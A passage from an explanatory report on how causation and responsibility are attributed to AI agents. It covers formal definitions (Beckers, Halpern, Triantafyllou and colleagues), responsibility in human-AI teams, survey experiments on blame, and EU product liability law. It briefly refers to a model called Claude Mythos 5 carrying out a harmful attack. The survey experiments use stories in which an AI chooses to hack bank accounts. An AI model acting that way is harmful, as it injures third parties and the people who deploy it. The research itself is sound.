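- **Control.** The agent had control over its action. For current AI systems, Beckers assumes this of any action that results from the program's correct operation.
- **Causation.** The action caused the outcome.
- **Knowledge.** The agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

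The last condition is circular as stated, because it uses responsibility to define responsibility. The table gives three ways to make it precise. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner did not define moral responsibility explicitly, so Beckers assembles their version from related definitions. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed the other earlier version.

| | Test of causation | The agent believed that another action would have been |
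|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | Direct NESS | Less likely to cause the outcome |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Halpern's 2015 definition | Less likely to be followed by the outcome |
| Beckers | Counterfactual NESS | Less likely to be followed by the outcome, or equally likely to be followed by it but less likely to cause it |

Direct NESS is Wright's test applied to a single step. Counterfactual NESS allows a chain of such steps. Like Beckers's 2021 definition, it also requires that some alternative action would not have led to the outcome along the same chain or any part of it.

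Tests of causation differ on whether an unused preparation is a cause. Suppose agent A approves a refund for agent B to send, B doesn't send it, and agent C sends one only because B did not. If A had withheld approval and B had tried to send the refund, the customer would not have received one. On Halpern's definition, A's approval is therefore part of a cause of the refund, together with B's inaction. Beckers, whose version of the example involves guns, argues that A's contribution caused nothing because nobody used it. The counterfactual NESS test gives the same result, because the approval is not a necessary part of any set of actual events that guaranteed the refund.

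The conditions on knowledge give different results when an agent expects the outcome to happen anyway. If A and B are each certain that the other will send a command to the evening batch, neither believes that its own command makes a refund more likely. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition, neither is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable, and under his condition both are responsible, because each could have avoided causing the refund without making a refund more likely.

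Braham and van Hees assess responsibility by asking whether the agent minimised its chance of causing the outcome. In Beckers's counterexample, an assassin can flip a switch that guarantees an explosion. If he leaves it off, a colleague has a 60 per cent chance of setting off the bomb, and because of how the detonators are wired, leaving the switch off would then count as one of the causes. Flipping the switch reduces his chance of causing the explosion from 60 to 40 per cent, but raises the chance of an explosion from 60 to 100 per cent. Beckers therefore compares the agent's chances of causing the outcome only between options that make the outcome itself equally likely.

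Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds how much an agent's action raises the probability of the outcome to a weighted measure of how much it raises the probability of causing that outcome. Suppose A thought B had a 10 per cent chance of sending a command, B thought A had a 90 per cent chance, and both sent one to the evening batch. By its own estimate, A raised the chance of a refund by 90 percentage points, and B by 10. The weighted part is the same for both, so A is more responsible under this definition. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each agent 1/2.

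All of this requires probabilities that represent what the agent believed, and a language model's answers may be a poor guide to its beliefs. If Claude Mythos 5's answers about the harm its attack would do reflected its beliefs, it met the knowledge condition. But if it was a divided system of the kind Lindsey describes, it is unclear which part's beliefs should count.

### Several agents acting over time

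Agents in a vote each act once, but in most runs they act repeatedly and react to each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies a standard model of such situations, in which several agents with incomplete information about the world take turns or act together. The paper converts the model into structural equations, using Gumbel-max sampling to determine what would have happened under other actions.

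One of Triantafyllou and colleagues' examples has the same form as the case of the agent that wrongly sends a refund at its first step and would otherwise have sent it at the second. By the but-for test, sending the refund and then doing nothing are a cause only together. They object that the agent did nothing only because it saw that the refund had gone out. They therefore count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that step in the imagined case. The second step fails this requirement, so sending the refund is the cause and the second step is held fixed.

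Halpern's 2015 definition gives the same answer here, but not in Triantafyllou and colleagues' other example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink, and the victim dies. If we hold fixed that the assassin poisoned the wine, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. Halpern's definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, even though the assassin would in fact have switched drinks. To exclude the bodyguard's choice, Triantafyllou and colleagues require that no smaller selection from the cause and the facts held fixed would also pass the test. The bodyguard's choice fails this requirement because the assassin's choice passes the test alone.

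The researchers tested how often this matters in simulations of the card game Goofspiel. In games with 12 actions, Halpern's definition violated the requirement about information for at least two actions in most runs, and the requirement about smaller selections for at least four causes. Correcting both violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the measure. The simulations show that the choice of definition has large effects, but the case for the new definition depends on the two stories.

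The measure of responsibility that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose also prevents an agent from halving its responsibility by being prepared to repeat its mistake. Under their adaptation of Chockler and Halpern's measure, the agent in the refund example has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because its own second step has to be held fixed. Its degree would have been 1 if it had not been ready to send the refund again. The new measure ignores an agent's own later actions when counting what must be held fixed, so the degree is 1 in both cases.

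Other researchers define responsibility by what an agent could have prevented. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts an agent as responsible if it had a strategy that guaranteed prevention whatever the others did. No single agent meets this standard after the 4–3 vote, because the other six could have approved the refund without it. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) assume instead that the other agents act as the causal model prescribes, and prove that a group's actions are then a cause under Halpern's definition exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent the outcome. Each of the four yes voters meets this second standard.

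*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, by Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, distinguishes causing an outcome from failing to prevent it. In its framework, a doctor who stays away while a patient dies may be strategically responsible, but doing nothing is not an actual cause. Actual causation alone would therefore be a poor standard of responsibility for AI agents, because their harmful choices are often omissions.

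### Blaming whoever does the most

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that measures based on actual causation or Shapley values tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task. They also want to judge an AI system by what it should have known, not only by its effect on the outcome.

One paper considers systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. For each error, the paper asks whether a human working alone would have made the same error.

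| | AI flagged the case | AI did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone would also have erred | Human | AI and designer of the flagging |
| Human alone would have been right | Not applicable | AI and designer of the flagging |

One test of this rule used chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. Of 158 errors, the stronger network would have avoided 73 and made the other 85 too. The AI had flagged only 2 of those 85. The rule therefore assigns 156 errors to the AI and the designer of the flagging, and 2 to the human.

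For 83 of those errors, flagging the case would not have changed the outcome. Qi and colleagues accept this, arguing that an AI should always consider whether to ask for help. That is a reasonable standard of conduct, but it makes the AI responsible for errors that its failure to ask did not cause. The experiment also does not show that the rule avoids overblaming, since the rule assigns almost every error to the party that decided most of the cases.

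Du and Chen's system reports such cases more clearly. Following the law of negligence, it separates four findings: what duty an agent had, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. An AI that fails to flag a hopeless case has breached a duty without affecting the outcome. Du and Chen applied the system to teams of language models solving maths problems. In these teams, several solvers propose answers and an aggregator has a declared duty about how to combine them. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so naming only one would have left out the other.

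That result depends on the duties the researchers assigned. When they kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70 per cent of cases.

Du and Chen's system never named a culprit in simulated accidents where nobody was at fault. Language models acting as judges always named one in these cases, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none".

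### How people assign causation

The definitions above try to match human judgement, which researchers can also measure. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants in the UK and the US. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants read a story in which a user's interactions with an AI end with someone's bank accounts being hacked. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the result. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

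The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who chose what | Causal rating of user | Causal rating of AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 |
| User asked for money, AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as the greater cause of the loss, although the AI carried it out. They thought the loss was about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, so their causal ratings reflected more than the but-for test. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI had little freedom to refuse.

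The third experiment swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack banks and the person did so, the person received the higher rating. When the AI only asked for money and the person chose to get it by hacking, the person's average rating was above 90 and the AI's was below 30. Participants therefore judged a human who followed orders more harshly than an AI that did the same.

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, which had either released the system despite tests showing that it could attack banks or failed to test for this. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions. The developer's causal rating was not significantly different from the user's when the user had ordered the hacking, and was similar to the AI's when the AI had chosen hacking. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI.

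In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the tool scored 78, the language model 69 and the user 25, about half the user's rating in the second experiment. The user had done exactly the same thing in both, so describing the software in more detail apparently reduced the user's share of the blame.

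Comparisons between experiments need some caution, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups separately and participants in the later experiments were several years older on average. All five experiments used variations of one story about a crime, so they show how people react to such a story, not how a jury would decide after hearing evidence.

### General and specific causation in court

Courts often distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused this claimant's harm. These correspond to type-level and token-level claims. The women who sued over Lipitor had to prove both kinds of causation. Experiments such as UK AISI's could help to establish only general causation.

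Proving specific causation against a software company can be very hard for someone without access to the software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the rules on liability for defective products, addresses this in Article 10. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but courts must presume a causal link in two situations:

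- The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that if similar cases have shown a type of defect to cause a type of harm, claimants need not prove the link again.
- Proving the link would be excessively difficult, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that a link is likely. Courts can presume a defect on the same basis.

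The presumption about typical damage turns a type-level claim into a token-level finding. Such inferences can be wrong, but the presumption determines who bears the loss when there is too little evidence about a single case. This is a significant change for some courts. Bird & Bird's *Has the revised Product Liability Directive reversed the burden of proof* cites a 2021 judgment in Barcelona that required conclusive proof of causation and rejected "probability judgments".

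Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It would not help the refund shop because, according to *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The EU also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules after incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing and before commercial release. Members of the European Parliament were divided on the idea in October, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

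Defendants can rebut the presumptions, but a company would usually need evidence from the run itself, because rates cannot show that a factor probably made no difference to a rare outcome. Claimants can ask a court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds, and according to the National Law Review, courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose it. Companies that sell agents therefore have legal as well as technical reasons to keep detailed records of the agents' runs.
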